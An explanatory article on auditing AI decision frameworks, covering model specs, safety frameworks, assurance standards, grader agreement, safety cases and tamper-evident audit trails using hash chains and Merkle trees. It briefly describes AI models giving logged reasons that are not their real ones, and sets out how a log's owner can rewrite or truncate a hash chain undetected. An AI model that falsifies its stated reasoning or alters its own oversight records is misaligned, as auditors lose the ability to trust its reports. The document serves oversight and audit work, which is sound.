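# Auditing AI decision frameworks: audit trails, published documentation and independent review

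## What decision frameworks, audit trails and audits are

An AI decision framework is a written set of rules that, according to its publisher, determines what an AI system outputs or what its developer may do with the system. Publishers sometimes also offer documents and logs as proof that the outputs or decisions were justified. An independent audit tests such a claim. The auditor, who neither made the claim nor depends on those who did, compares it with evidence and reports how far the evidence supports it.

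Rules, records and audits can exist without one another. For example, a team may publish excellent rules but keep no record of whether its system followed them, or it may keep complete and accurate records of a system that followed bad rules.

### Two kinds of decision framework

Some decision frameworks govern how a model behaves. One is OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document first released in 2024. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a "chain of command" as the centre of the document. Each rule and instruction has an authority level, and when two conflict, the model should follow the one with the higher level. For example, neither users nor developers can override the hard rule against helping with a bomb, but a user who asks the model to mock him can generally override the default against abuse.

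Whether an insulting reply breaks the rules can depend on the conversation, so an auditor checking outputs needs the whole exchange, including any instructions from the developer of the product the user was using.

The Model Spec also partly describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave in future. OpenAI aims to write it up to three months ahead of what its models do, and concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect it. On 29 October 2026 the company published a new version, which OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents as a reorganisation around five underlying values. The previous version dated from 18 August, according to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026). Answers from September and November therefore fall under different versions, even if the differences are often small. Mowshowitz (2026),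 in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the versions and found them similar in philosophy and in practice. His main new complaint was that many of the added examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on difficult cases, where an auditor would most want it.

For its Claude models, Anthropic instead wrote *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a detailed description of the values and behaviour it intends, which is also used in training. The company generally prefers cultivating good judgement to setting strict rules, apart from a short list of things the model should never do. It acknowledges that clear rules make violations easier to identify, and that judgement adapts better to new situations but somewhat reduces predictability, transparency and "evaluability". Two competent auditors could assess the same answer against the constitution and disagree without either making a mistake.

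Neither Anthropic's constitution nor OpenAI's Model Spec contains everything that shapes a model's behavior. Anthropic may use more specific guidelines in training without publishing them widely, though it wants the constitution's principles to explain each one. OpenAI does not present the Model Spec as covering every internal policy distinction, or monitoring, memory and other product features. An outsider with only the published text may therefore not know all the rules that were in force.

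The other kind of framework is a safety framework, in which an AI developer states which risks it tracks, at what thresholds it acts, and what it must do before it trains, uses or releases a model. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, covers risks from the most advanced capabilities and the safeguards needed as those risks rise. A safety framework governs decisions by people in the company, so auditors need test results, approvals and their dates, rather than the conversations they would need to audit a behaviour framework.

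In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) reviewed policies from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic against four categories of risk. They judged that the policies fully covered information security risks, such as the theft of a model, but only partially covered deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by the system, and social effects such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

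That finding concerns adequacy, which is whether a framework would achieve its purpose if its publisher followed it. Adherence is whether the publisher did follow it, and a company can adhere perfectly by promising very little.

### Audit trails

An audit trail is a time-ordered record of events, outputs and approvals that lets an outsider reconstruct what happened, when, and who authorised it. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) adds that the record should be tamper-evident, meaning that later changes to it can be detected.

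Ojewale and colleagues illustrate the need for audit trails with a hypothetical bank that adapts a language model to answer customers' questions about mortgages, while human loan officers keep the authority to lend. Months later, a customer complains that the assistant steered him to a product that the bank's underwriters then found unsuitable for his income. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was live that day, which instructions and settings it ran under, who approved the release, and whether anyone pushed through an emergency fix. They write that in many organisations these facts are spread across experiment trackers, configuration files and email threads, and are hard to put in order.

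Other kinds of documentation do not fill this gap. A model card, the developer's summary of a model's abilities and limits, describes the model at one moment, usually its release. Engineers' logs track technical changes closely but often leave out who agreed to a change and why. Even a complete log of the assistant's answers may not let an outsider work out which rules and model were in place at the time.

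### Audits, and who carries them out

People use "testing", "assessment", "audit" and "certification" loosely, and a publisher can gain from the confusion. A test gives a system questions or scenarios and examines its responses. Brundage and colleagues use "evaluation" for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it, and "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true. They use "assessment" to cover either or both.

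An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. In their definition, it is a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. An audit therefore needs criteria, the benchmarks against which the auditor judges the claim. Its conclusion also has an assurance level, the degree of confidence it warrants, which depends on the evidence the auditor could access.

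Certification is a formal statement that a product, system or organisation meets a named standard, usually for a set period. It may rest on an audit, but it reduces the findings to a yes or a no. This format suits AI systems poorly because they change often. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion accurate on the day of the assessment may mislead within days or weeks, and they want certificates to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold.

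Auditors ordinarily classify reviews by who conducts them. In a first-party review, an organisation examines itself. A second-party review is done by someone with a direct stake in the organisation, typically a customer checking a supplier, as when a bank inspects the company that sells it a language model. A third-party review is done by someone outside that relationship. An audit must be third-party to be independent, but that alone does not make it independent.

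Some real cases don't fit these categories well. For example, OpenAI and Anthropic have each assessed the safety of the other's systems. Each reviewer was outside the company it assessed but was also a direct competitor, with an interest both in finding faults and in keeping the exchange polite.

### Where the idea came from

These practices are modelled on the financial audit, in which outside accountants examine a company's confidential books and publish an opinion that investors can use. Brundage and colleagues borrow its pairing of checks on specific claims with a broader look at the company's internal controls, its sharp distinction between error and fraud, and its acceptance that an auditor's judgement is indispensable.

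They also take warnings from financial auditing. In their account, the collapses of Enron and Wirecard illustrate what happens when auditors get most of their revenue from a few large clients. The public also tends to believe that an audit guarantees the absence of fraud, while auditors work to a more limited mandate. This mismatch is called the "expectations gap", and anyone who reads "audited" on an AI product's website could misunderstand the word in the same way.

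Audits of algorithms began to matter when outsiders tested deployed systems and exposed discriminatory results. Ojewale and colleagues say this work played a central role, but that the outsiders could typically see little of internal processes or logs. That limitation prompted calls for auditing inside the organisation throughout a system's development, and in 2020 Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues set out a framework for it. Internal auditors can see far more than outsiders, but their claim to independence is much weaker.

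Proposals for auditing the companies that build the most advanced models are meant to give auditors both access and independence. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues called for "frontier AI auditing", in which third parties with deep and secure access to non-public information verify a developer's safety and security claims and evaluate its practices. They wrote that auditing in this full sense did not yet exist. Third-party assessment was a growing field at the end of 2025, but most evaluators had only the access of an ordinary user. They did count a few early examples at the lowest of their four proposed assurance levels, including the evaluation nonprofit METR's review of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

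The idea has since reached the White House. On 29 September 2026, executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA signed a voluntary document that includes a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator on safety practices. However, evaluators said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that no standards yet govern how they work with the companies they evaluate or what goes into their reports.

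### The example log

An invented case shows the problem an auditor faces. A team builds an advice assistant and publishes 12 rules for it, along with a log of 10,000 answers (the "example log"). The log gives the rule each answer cites and a reason, and 50 of the answers concern emergencies. The same team wrote the rules and the reasons, graded the answers, and claims that at least 99% of them were justified.

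The claim allows for up to 100 unjustified answers. All 50 emergency answers could be among them and the claim would still be true.

The word "justified" is harder to define than the number. Suppose a user writes that her father has chest pain and a numb arm. The assistant tells her to call an ambulance, cites a rule that emergencies go to the emergency services, and gives the reason that the symptoms suggest a heart attack. Calling that answer justified may mean that it was right because the father needed an ambulance, that the rules permitted it, or that the assistant produced it for the reason in the log, which would make the reason a faithful explanation.

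An answer can meet some of these conditions without meeting the others. If a rule contains an out-of-date emergency number, an answer that repeats the number is permitted but wrong. If the rules forbid naming medicines, an answer that names the correct medicine breaks them. If the assistant recommends an ambulance whenever the word "chest" appears, the answer about the father is right and permitted, but the logged reason is false, and the assistant will also recommend an ambulance to someone who asks about moving a chest of drawers. OpenAI describes the general problem that a model can produce the "right" outputs in training for unintended reasons, and then behave in unintended ways in new situations. Anthropic wants Claude's visible reasoning to reflect the reasoning that drives its behaviour, but only evidence about the model can show whether it does.

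*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes a real evaluation similar to the example log. It measured how well six OpenAI models followed OpenAI's Model Spec in 596 short test conversations covering 225 points in the text. OpenAI's researchers used the company's models to help prepare the conversations and a short rubric for each explaining what compliance would mean. GPT-5 Thinking, itself an OpenAI model, graded every response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. Compliance rates ranged from 72% for GPT-4o, the oldest of the models, to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking.

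OpenAI wrote the rules, the questions and the rubrics, and the model that did the grading also scored highest. The grades may still be right. The team had people label sample responses and checked that the rubrics led to the same verdicts, which is more than the publisher of the example log has done. Guo and Wolfe also acknowledge that the prompts are few for such a broad document, that they are everyday requests that don't try to trick the model, and that the scores are not weighted by importance or by how often each situation arises in real use. But this is still a first-party review, and it measures whether the rules permitted the answers, not whether the model's stated reasons were its real ones.

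An auditor faced with the example log would take the claim apart in roughly this order, since a bad result early on can make the later ones worthless:

1. What does the team mean by "justified", and which version of the 12 rules applied to each answer? Until the team settles this, no evidence can count against the claim.
2. Does the log hold every answer the assistant gave, and would a later edit show? A score of 99% means little if someone deleted the failures first.
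3. Did the recorded reason actually produce the answer?
4. Do the answers hold up when people outside the team grade a sample of them, and does the assistant give similar answers when the auditor puts the questions again?
5. How much of this can an outsider settle from the published documents, and for what does the auditor need the team's internal records, systems and staff?
6. Who chose the auditor, who pays, and what did the team decline to show?
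7. Does any outside standard or law apply? If none does, the auditor must either accept the team's 12 rules as the criteria or defend a choice of others.
8. What conclusion does the evidence allow, about which answers, and for how long?

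## Turning "the outputs are justified" into claims that can be tested

An auditor cannot test "at least 99% of the answers were justified" as a single claim, because it combines several claims that need different evidence. Financial auditors split up statements such as "sales were £4 million" for the same reason, and their method works fairly well for AI answers.

### The assertions of a financial audit

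Financial auditors divide a company's accounts into "assertions", each of which can be false in its own way. The British list is in the FRC's *ISA (UK) 315* (2020), a standard from the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council. It has six assertions about transactions, and the FRC lets auditors reword them as long as they still cover everything. For the example log, they become:

| Assertion | What it means for the example log | One way to test it |
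|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | The assistant really gave each answer in the log. | Pick entries from the log and look for the same exchanges in users' accounts. |
| Completeness | The log omits no answer that the assistant gave. | Pick exchanges from users' accounts and look for them in the log. |
| Accuracy | Each entry reproduces the question, the answer and the cited rule correctly. | Compare entries with users' copies, word for word. |
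| Cutoff | Each answer appears in the right period, and so under the version of the rules then in force. | Check the answers from the days on either side of a rule change. |
| Classification | Each answer is in the right class, such as emergency or ordinary advice. | Look for emergencies among the answers outside the emergency class. |
| Presentation | The published summary describes the entries fairly and in enough detail. | Recalculate the total, then calculate it for emergencies alone. |

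The errors an audit test can find depend on where the test starts. ACCA, an accountancy body, explains in a guide for its students that auditors check whether recorded sales happened by tracing them from the ledger back to the customers' orders. To find sales missing from the ledger, they start with the orders and trace them forward. Similarly, reading the example log won't reveal an answer that someone deleted from it, so the auditor needs a starting point outside the log.

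Sometimes auditors have no good way to check records against the events they describe. The FRC gives the example of a telephone company, whose auditors cannot observe past calls and so typically test the systems that capture and bill them. An auditor of the example log may likewise have to test the logging software as well as the entries.

Classification may be the most important assertion here, because the 50 emergency answers are the ones that the team labelled as emergencies. If the assistant mistook a heart attack for indigestion, that answer is probably among the other 9,950, and a perfect score on the 50 would not reveal it.

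The FRC asks auditors to consider both the likelihood and the size of an error, and an unlikely error can still be a high risk if it would be very large. An auditor would therefore want a separate claim about emergencies. If that claim set a 99% threshold, one bad answer in 50 would fail it, because that is a 2% failure rate.

These six assertions are mainly about the record. The FRC notes that managers of public bodies often also assert that transactions followed the law or some other authority, which is the closest parallel to the claim that the 12 rules permitted each answer. None of these seven assertions covers whether a permitted purchase was wise or whether the buyer's recorded reason was the real one. The auditor of the example log has to add the equivalent claims for its answers, that each answer was right and that the logged reason produced it. The team's one claim is now nine,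 and the team's evidence may bear on only a few of them.

### Whether the rules can serve as criteria

To decide whether an answer was permitted or right, an auditor needs criteria. The main international standard for assurance on anything other than past financial statements is the IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013). The IAASB, or International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, writes standards for accountants. It requires criteria to have five characteristics:

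- Relevance: the criteria produce information that helps the intended readers make decisions. Rules about tone won't help a parent decide whether a child can rely on the assistant's medical advice.
- Completeness: they leave out nothing that could reasonably affect those decisions. Rules that never mention medicines would be incomplete if people often ask the assistant about medicines.
- Reliability: different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances get reasonably consistent results.
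- Neutrality: they produce information that is free from bias. A rule that counts every refusal as justified favours an assistant that refuses a lot.
- Understandability: the intended readers can understand the information that results.

The IAASB adds that vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. A rule that "answers should be sensible" would be too vague, and so might some of the wording in AI developers' frameworks.

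If the team will not fix unsuitable criteria, the auditor should normally refuse to treat the job as an assurance engagement. An auditor who discovers the problem later must consider withdrawing. If the auditor carries on, the report must state an exception, reject the claim or decline to give a conclusion. If only some of the criteria are suitable, the auditor can report on those alone, though the report may need to make clear that it does not cover the rest. For the example log, this might mean reporting on whether emergency answers gave the correct telephone number, but not on whether the advice was "balanced".

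### Adherence, adequacy and circular claims

Even when the rules are clear, the auditor has to distinguish adherence to them from the adequacy of the answers. An assistant that answered every question with "please consult a professional" might never break any of the 12 rules, but nobody would get any advice. The auditor can test adherence with the team's rules and a trustworthy log, but testing adequacy requires outside evidence, such as doctors' opinions of the answers or outcomes for the people who followed them.

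A publisher can blur this difference by defining "justified" as "consistent with this framework". A reader who sees that 99% of answers were justified will probably think the answers were good, when the team has only claimed that they followed the framework. That claim is still informative, because an assistant can break a rule that forbids something. A more honest wording would be "at least 99% of answers complied with version 3 of our rules".

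The problem is worse if the rules forbid nothing. Suppose rule 12 lets the assistant depart from the other 11 whenever circumstances call for it, and the team decides when they do. The team can then declare any answer consistent with the framework, so the score reflects only how lenient the team is. An auditor can easily check for this by asking the team, before grading starts, to write down a few answers that would count as unjustified. If the team can't, its claim that the outputs are justified can't be tested.

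The IAASB allows criteria designed for a single engagement, but considers them unsuitable if they lead to information or a report that misleads the intended readers. It says it is desirable for those readers, or whoever commissions the audit, to acknowledge that the criteria suit their purposes. If the team commissions its own audit, its acknowledgement is worth little. By contrast, auditors may generally presume that criteria are suitable if they come from law, or from a recognised expert body that follows a transparent process and meets the readers' needs. The IAASB also tells auditors to consider who selected the criteria and how much room there is for bias in applying them.

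### An attempt at outside criteria

An auditor who does not accept the team's rules as a test of adequacy needs other criteria. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers a set that outsiders could apply to many kinds of system. The researchers, from Carnegie Mellon University, call their method "assurance" because they associate "audit" with checking outcomes after deployment and finding fault. Their method also examines the development process, and they want assessors to use it throughout the system's life.

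It has four parts. A table sets out who is responsible for what at each stage, from the first idea to monitoring after release. An interview script has questions for each role, including the system's users and the people it affects. A "maturity matrix" describes lagging, basic, intermediate and industry-leading practice on each topic. A template sets the form of the final report.

The matrix grades each topic twice, once for process and once for outcome. For example, when the topic is whether a system suits the organisation, the process grade depends on whether the team studied how people do the task today, and the outcome grade depends on whether the system fits into their work. This split is similar but not identical to the one between adherence and adequacy, because a team can follow a careful process that no rule required. The whole system then gets one of four overall grades, including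 "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", so an organisation can't pass by withholding its records.

Kim and colleagues tried the method on two systems. One was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private company, which had already shut it down. They interviewed four employees and learned that leaders had pushed for the project to show that the business was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that it was feasible. The other system, still in testing, was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance. There they interviewed seven people, one of whom wanted to know how the model affected people seeking housing but had no way to find out.

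Inspecting the outputs alone would probably have missed both problems. But the trials tested only part of the method, because the researchers did not collect data on the systems' outcomes, such as recorded model performance. They also used the first system to develop the matrix, so that trial was hardly an independent test. Kim and colleagues call their evidence exploratory and say a real test of effectiveness would need a randomised study over time. Their funding came partly through a university centre sponsored by PwC, a large accounting firm that may have an interest in a market for AI assurance.

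They also interviewed six practitioners, who mostly found the method comprehensive and easy to learn. One thought it less applicable to general-purpose AI, and another could not "fathom" any organisation they had worked with submitting to third-party assurance. Three warned of errors, for example from inconsistent judgements between assessors. The grade boundaries are based on earlier literature and the researchers' own experience of building AI systems, so they do not yet have the standing the IAASB gives to criteria from law or a recognised expert body.

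### When two reviewers disagree

An auditor can measure whether assessors judge consistently. Suppose two reviewers separately grade the same 100 entries from the example log. Both accept 80 as justified and both reject 5. Reviewer A alone accepts 8 of the other 15, and reviewer B alone accepts the remaining 7. They agree on 85% of the entries.

However, A accepted 88 entries and B accepted 87, and two people who accept nearly everything will often agree by luck. If they had handed out their verdicts at random in those proportions, both would have accepted an entry 0.88 × 0.87 = 76.56% of the time and both would have rejected it 0.12 × 0.13 = 1.56% of the time. That makes 78.12% agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

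kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

= (0.85 − 0.7812) / (1 − 0.7812) ≈ 0.31

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance, so 0.31 is poor for a claim as precise as the team's. If each entry has one correct verdict, one of the reviewers must be wrong about each of the 15 disputed entries. That is at least 15 mistakes in 200 verdicts, or an average error rate of at least 7.5%. The team's claim depends on whether 1% of the answers were unjustified, and reviewers who make that many mistakes cannot tell a log that is 99% justified from one that is 97% justified.

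Some entries may have no single correct verdict because the rules leave the matter open. If so, the percentage depends on how disagreements between reviewers are counted. It is 95% if an answer fails only when both reviewers reject it, and 80% if one rejection is enough.

Both figures are below 99%, and the auditor should start with the five entries that both reviewers rejected. If each of the five breaks a clear rule, the team's claim is very doubtful regardless of the kappa, though any sample of 100 has sampling error. Reviewers can make the same mistake, however, and with agreement this poor, even a much better score would not confirm the claim.

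When failures are rare, a few disagreements between reviewers lower kappa sharply. If one reviewer accepts all 100 entries and the other accepts 99, they agree 99% of the time, but their kappa is exactly 0. An auditor who wants to know whether the reviewers can recognise a bad answer should therefore also give them a batch with many suspected failures.

### Whether the rules determine an answer

Low agreement may mean that the reviewers are careless or that the rules do not settle the question. To tell which, the auditor can take questions where two rules favor different answers, write two opposing answers to each, and ask careful reviewers which answers the rules permit. If the reviewers find that both are permitted, the rules leave the choice open, and if they find that neither is, the rules contradict each other.

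Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, did something similar with 150,000 pairs of values. They drew the pairs at random from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, then had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. They also generated versions in which the user already leans towards one of the values. In one request, a user asks for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising the board that moving to cloud computing will halve IT costs.

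This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, and the researchers analysed a more varied subset of 300,000. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded to them. With help from Claude 4 Opus, the researchers scored each response from 0 (strongly opposing a value) to 6 (strongly favouring it), and they measured disagreement by the spread of the scores. At least two models disagreed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged substantially in over 70,000.

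Models from different companies follow different rules, so disagreement between them alone reveals little about any one framework. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked at five OpenAI models that share the Model Spec. Three AI models graded the responses against the Model Spec by majority vote, and a verdict of "ambiguous" counted as a failure. All five OpenAI models failed in 1.1% of a random sample of 1,000 scenarios, and in 5.1% of a sample of 1,000 scenarios on which the OpenAI models strongly disagreed.

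The reasoning is that if five quite different responses all break the rules, it may be impossible to follow them all. In one case, helping with a request that might serve legitimate research broke the safety restrictions, but refusing broke the principle of assuming good intentions. The inference is plausible but not certain, because five models from one company could share the same fault.

In other cases, the rules permitted too much. When a user in a dangerous situation asked how to build self-defence tools, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a firearm. Some suggested safer ways to protect oneself and others offered nothing. The graders passed them all, so "compliant" in such a case means little more than that the rules didn't forbid the response.

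The graders also disagreed with each other. Across 5,000 responses, Claude 4 Sonnet found problems in 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 36.5% and OpenAI's o3 in 35.5%. Each pair agreed on between 68% and 77% of the responses, and Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among three or more raters, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response provided it. o3 passed the response because it contained no falsehoods, while Claude failed it because leaving out established science made it less accurate. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the Model Spec rather than to graders missing something.

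How the graders' votes were counted made an even larger difference than the choice of grader. In the scenarios with the most disagreement, all five OpenAI models failed 9.7% of the time by majority vote, but 49.4% of the time when one grader's objection was enough to fail a model.

The researchers built the scenarios to be difficult, so these are not failure rates for everyday use. The graders were AI models, and both the models and the version of the Model Spec date from 2025. The result still bears on evaluations like OpenAI's own, in which a single model graded every response. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes the underlying difficulty, which is that whoever ranks the outputs has a lot of discretion where principles conflict or leave gaps. The team behind the example log could reduce that discretion with sharper definitions and more worked examples, but the 10,000 answers already in the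 log would still fall under the old rules.

### How much confidence the auditor offers

Once the claims and criteria are fixed, the auditor and the team have to agree on how much work the auditor will do to support the conclusion. The IAASB distinguishes two types of engagement. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, and then gives a positive opinion, such as "in our opinion, at least 99% of the answers complied with the rules". For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk and gives a weaker conclusion, such as "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the claim is materially wrong".

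For the example log, limited assurance might involve asking the team how it compiled the log, identifying where errors are likely and checking some entries there. If something looked wrong, the auditor would have to investigate until the doubt was resolved. For reasonable assurance, the auditor would also have to evaluate the team's controls over the log and confirm that they were in place, which would require more than asking the staff responsible.

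A website that describes its AI product as "independently assured" may be relying on either reasonable or limited assurance, so a reader needs to see the wording of the conclusion to tell which. A team also can't make up for a weak claim by choosing limited assurance, the cheaper option, because both types require suitable criteria. Nor does the IAASB accept a lack of evidence as a reason to switch from reasonable to limited assurance during an engagement. Even reasonable assurance is not proof, since the IAASB expects the evidence to be persuasive rather than conclusive.

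### Putting the claims back together

Breaking a claim into parts does not show that the parts together support the publisher's overall claim. Safety engineers handle this with a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) traces the safety case's formal introduction to the British nuclear industry in 1965.

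Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, describe a common format with three elements. A claim is a statement that is either true or false. Evidence is material that establishes facts, such as test results. The argument is the reasoning that connects them, and publishers of AI documentation often leave it out. A small case for the advice assistant might go like this:

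- Main claim: when an adult in Britain describes the symptoms of a heart attack, this version of the assistant tells them to ring 999 at least 99% of the time.
- Argument: the assistant can fail such a person by not recognising the symptoms or by giving the wrong instruction. If both failures are rare enough in tests, and the public is using the version that the team tested, the main claim holds.
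- Sub-claim 1: the assistant recognises the symptoms. Evidence: its responses to 1,000 descriptions written by emergency doctors.
- Sub-claim 2: once it recognises them, it gives the right instruction. Evidence: a check of the wording of each response.
- Sub-claim 3: the live version is the one that the team tested. Evidence: the release records.

An auditor can now challenge each part separately. The evidence for sub-claim 1 may be weak, because doctors describe symptoms differently from frightened relatives. The argument may have a gap, because the assistant could put the instruction at the end of a long answer, where users may not read it. The main claim does not cover children or other countries, so the team cannot use it to advertise the assistant as generally safe.

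Lee and colleagues argue that this method is harder to apply to AI systems. Aircraft engineers work from precise specifications and can analyse most hazards in advance, but developers discover many of a language model's abilities and failures only after training it. There is also often no agreed right answer to test against, so the argument may have to show instead that the system is no worse than whatever people used before. Sub-claim 3 may be the most fragile. Many organisations build products on another company's model, which that company can update without telling them. The team's case would then stop applying, possibly without the team knowing.

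## What an audit trail must record and how alterations are detected

An audit trail should record each release of the advice assistant, the approvals behind it, and every answer the assistant gives. Without release records made at the time, the team cannot show that the public is using the version it tested. An auditor also has to check whether anyone has altered the trail, and whether it was true and complete in the first place. Cryptography can reveal alterations very reliably, but it does much less to show that the records were true and complete.

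### Events and approvals

Ojewale and colleagues follow a language model through five stages and list what the trail should hold at each. In their example of a bank with a mortgage assistant, a provider trains the base model and the bank does the rest:

- Training the base model: the provider records the source and licence of each part of the training data, how it filtered the data, the settings of the training run, and the tests it relied on when it released the model.
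- Choosing a base model: the bank records the exact version, where it got it, any limits in the licence, the uses it intends, and who is responsible for the project.
- Adapting and testing it: the bank trains the model further on old customer-service transcripts. It records which version of the transcripts it used, who approved them, what the tests covered, and who authorised the release on what conditions. Prompts, search indexes and safety rules need version numbers too, because a change to any of them can change the answers.
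- Deployment: the bank records which version went live, when, for which customers and with which settings, and who has the power to withdraw it.
- Operation: the bank records how much customers use the assistant, the results of regular checks, complaints and incidents, and the reason and approval for every update.

An audit trail records people's decisions in separate entries. An approval authorises a step, such as using a dataset. A waiver lets staff depart from a normal control for a limited time or purpose. An attestation is a statement that something is true, for example that testing is complete. Each entry names the person responsible and gives the reason, the scope and any conditions. An attestation doesn't prove that the statement is true, but an auditor who finds that it is false can see from the entry whom to ask.

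Small pieces of software called emitters send the technical entries. One in the training program reports when a run starts and ends, and another in the release system reports what went live. The entries go to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone change old ones in normal use. An auditor's interface can check the entries for alterations, filter them by model or date, and compare two releases. Every entry has fields for an identifier, the time, the system, whoever or whatever acted, the type of event, further details, and identifiers for the model, dataset and deployment.

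The bank's investigation depends on the identifiers. Suppose the bank was updating its assistant in stages, so that two versions were live on the day the customer asked about his mortgage. If the record of his conversation has a time but no deployment identifier, the bank cannot tell which version answered him, so it doesn't know which prompt, test results or approvals to examine, even if it kept them all.

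The assistant looks up rates and eligibility rules in the bank's product catalogue. If nobody kept what the catalogue returned, the investigation could still fail, because the bank can't tell whether the model misread a correct rule or repeated an outdated one. The bank then wouldn't know whether to change the model or the catalogue.

Ojewale and colleagues built part of their design as a small open-source Python library. A few lines of code attach it to a common training program, a command-line tool collects the details of each approval from staff, and a checking function reports the first sign of alteration. This shows that programmers can add a trail to ordinary tools without much work, but the researchers published no measurements of speed or storage and left the question of how auditors would use such a trail to future studies. The component that monitors the live system keeps only a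 fingerprint of each question and answer, with an optional short preview. Auditors can use the fingerprint to confirm that a saved conversation is unaltered, but not to recover one that the bank has deleted.

Even a perfect audit trail establishes only the order of events. If complaints to a bank rise the week after it deploys a new prompt, the bank still has to work out whether the prompt caused the increase.

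### The record of a single answer

The example log holds 10,000 answers, each with a cited rule and a reason. That is too little for most of the tests an auditor would want to run. A full entry would have at least ten fields:

| Field | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Input: the user's exact words | Reviewers can't tell whether the assistant missed a symptom or the user never mentioned it. |
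| Context: earlier messages and the developer's instructions | An insulting reply looks like a fault when the user had asked for it. |
| Model and prompt version | The auditor can't connect the answer to any tests or approvals. |
| Settings, such as how much randomness the model uses | The auditor can't repeat the answer under the same conditions. |
| Retrieved material | A bad source looks like a bad model. |
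| Tool calls, with their details and results | The entry shows that the assistant sent an email, but not to whom. |
| Output, as the user saw it | Reviewers grade a warning that another program removed before the user saw it. |
| Rule cited, and the version of the rules | Reviewers apply a rule that did not exist yet. |
| Human override: who changed what | The assistant gets credit for an answer that an employee rewrote. |
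| Time | The auditor can't place the answer in a reporting period. |

An audit trail can easily omit the details of tool calls. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) examines a draft standard for AI agents, which are AI systems that act through tools such as email. The draft's minimum audit record includes the action the agent requested, but not details that determine its effect, such as the recipient. An auditor with only that minimum couldn't check whether the agent followed a rule about who may receive a document.

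Zhao also wants entries to carry a correlation identifier, a shared reference number that lets an auditor match the agent's record of an action to another system's record of it. In the example, the assistant and the service that delivers its answers could store the same number.

### Hashes and hash chains

Most methods for detecting alterations use a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, the function in Ojewale and colleagues' library, produces a 256-bit hash, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but adding one comma changes it completely. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. An auditor who records a log's hash in March can therefore compute it again in June to check whether anyone has changed the log.

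A log that is still growing needs a hash chain, in which the hash of each entry also depends on the hash before it:

hash of entry *n* = H(hash of entry *n* − 1, contents of entry *n*)

Suppose someone edits entry 4,000 of the example log. The entry's contents no longer match its hash. If the editor recalculates that hash, entry 4,001 no longer matches, and so on to the end of the log. The editor must recalculate 6,001 hashes to hide the change.

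A hash chain catches people who can edit an entry but can't rewrite everything after it. The team that runs the log can usually rewrite all of it, and an ordinary computer can do so in under a second. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a permission system for AI agents, acknowledges that someone with enough access can replace a whole chain, and that only a copy of its latest hash held elsewhere will reveal the change.

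Cutting off the end of the log is easier still, because the first 9,500 entries form a valid chain without the last 500. Ojewale and colleagues write that an auditor can detect truncation by recalculating the chain, but this works only if the auditor knows from another source what the final hash should be. For stronger protection, they suggest submitting hashes to an outside timestamping service, which an auditor should treat as essential when auditing the log's owner.

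Digital signatures have a similar weakness. A signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key approved an entry, but a team that holds its own key can sign a new version of the log. *NovaFabric* (2026) credits Schneier and Kelsey with a method that stops an intruder from secretly altering entries written before the break-in. This suits a company worried about hackers, but an auditor has to consider that the log's owner may be the one altering it and may have kept a copy of the original key.

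### Merkle trees

To check a chain, the auditor needs every entry in it. That is awkward if a user wants to confirm that one answer is in the log, since the other 9,999 belong to other people. A Merkle tree solves this by combining hashes in pairs until only one, the root, is left. Here is a tree for a log of eight entries:

```
                    root
              /              \
           P                    Q
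         /   \                /   \
       K       L            M       N
      / \     / \          / \     / \
     a   b   c   d        e   f   g   h
     1   2   3   4        5   6   7   8
```

The letters a to h are the hashes of entries 1 to 8. K is the hash of a and b together, P is the hash of K and L, and the root is the hash of P and Q. A change to any entry changes every hash above it, including the root.

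Suppose a user has a copy of entry 3 and knows the root. To prove that the entry is in the log, the team sends three hashes: d, K and Q. The user then takes four steps:

1. Hash entry 3 to get c.
2. Hash c and d together to get L.
3. Hash K and L together to get P.
4. Hash P and Q together and compare the result with the root.

If they match, the log contains entry 3 in exactly that form. This is an inclusion proof, and it reveals nothing readable about the other seven entries.

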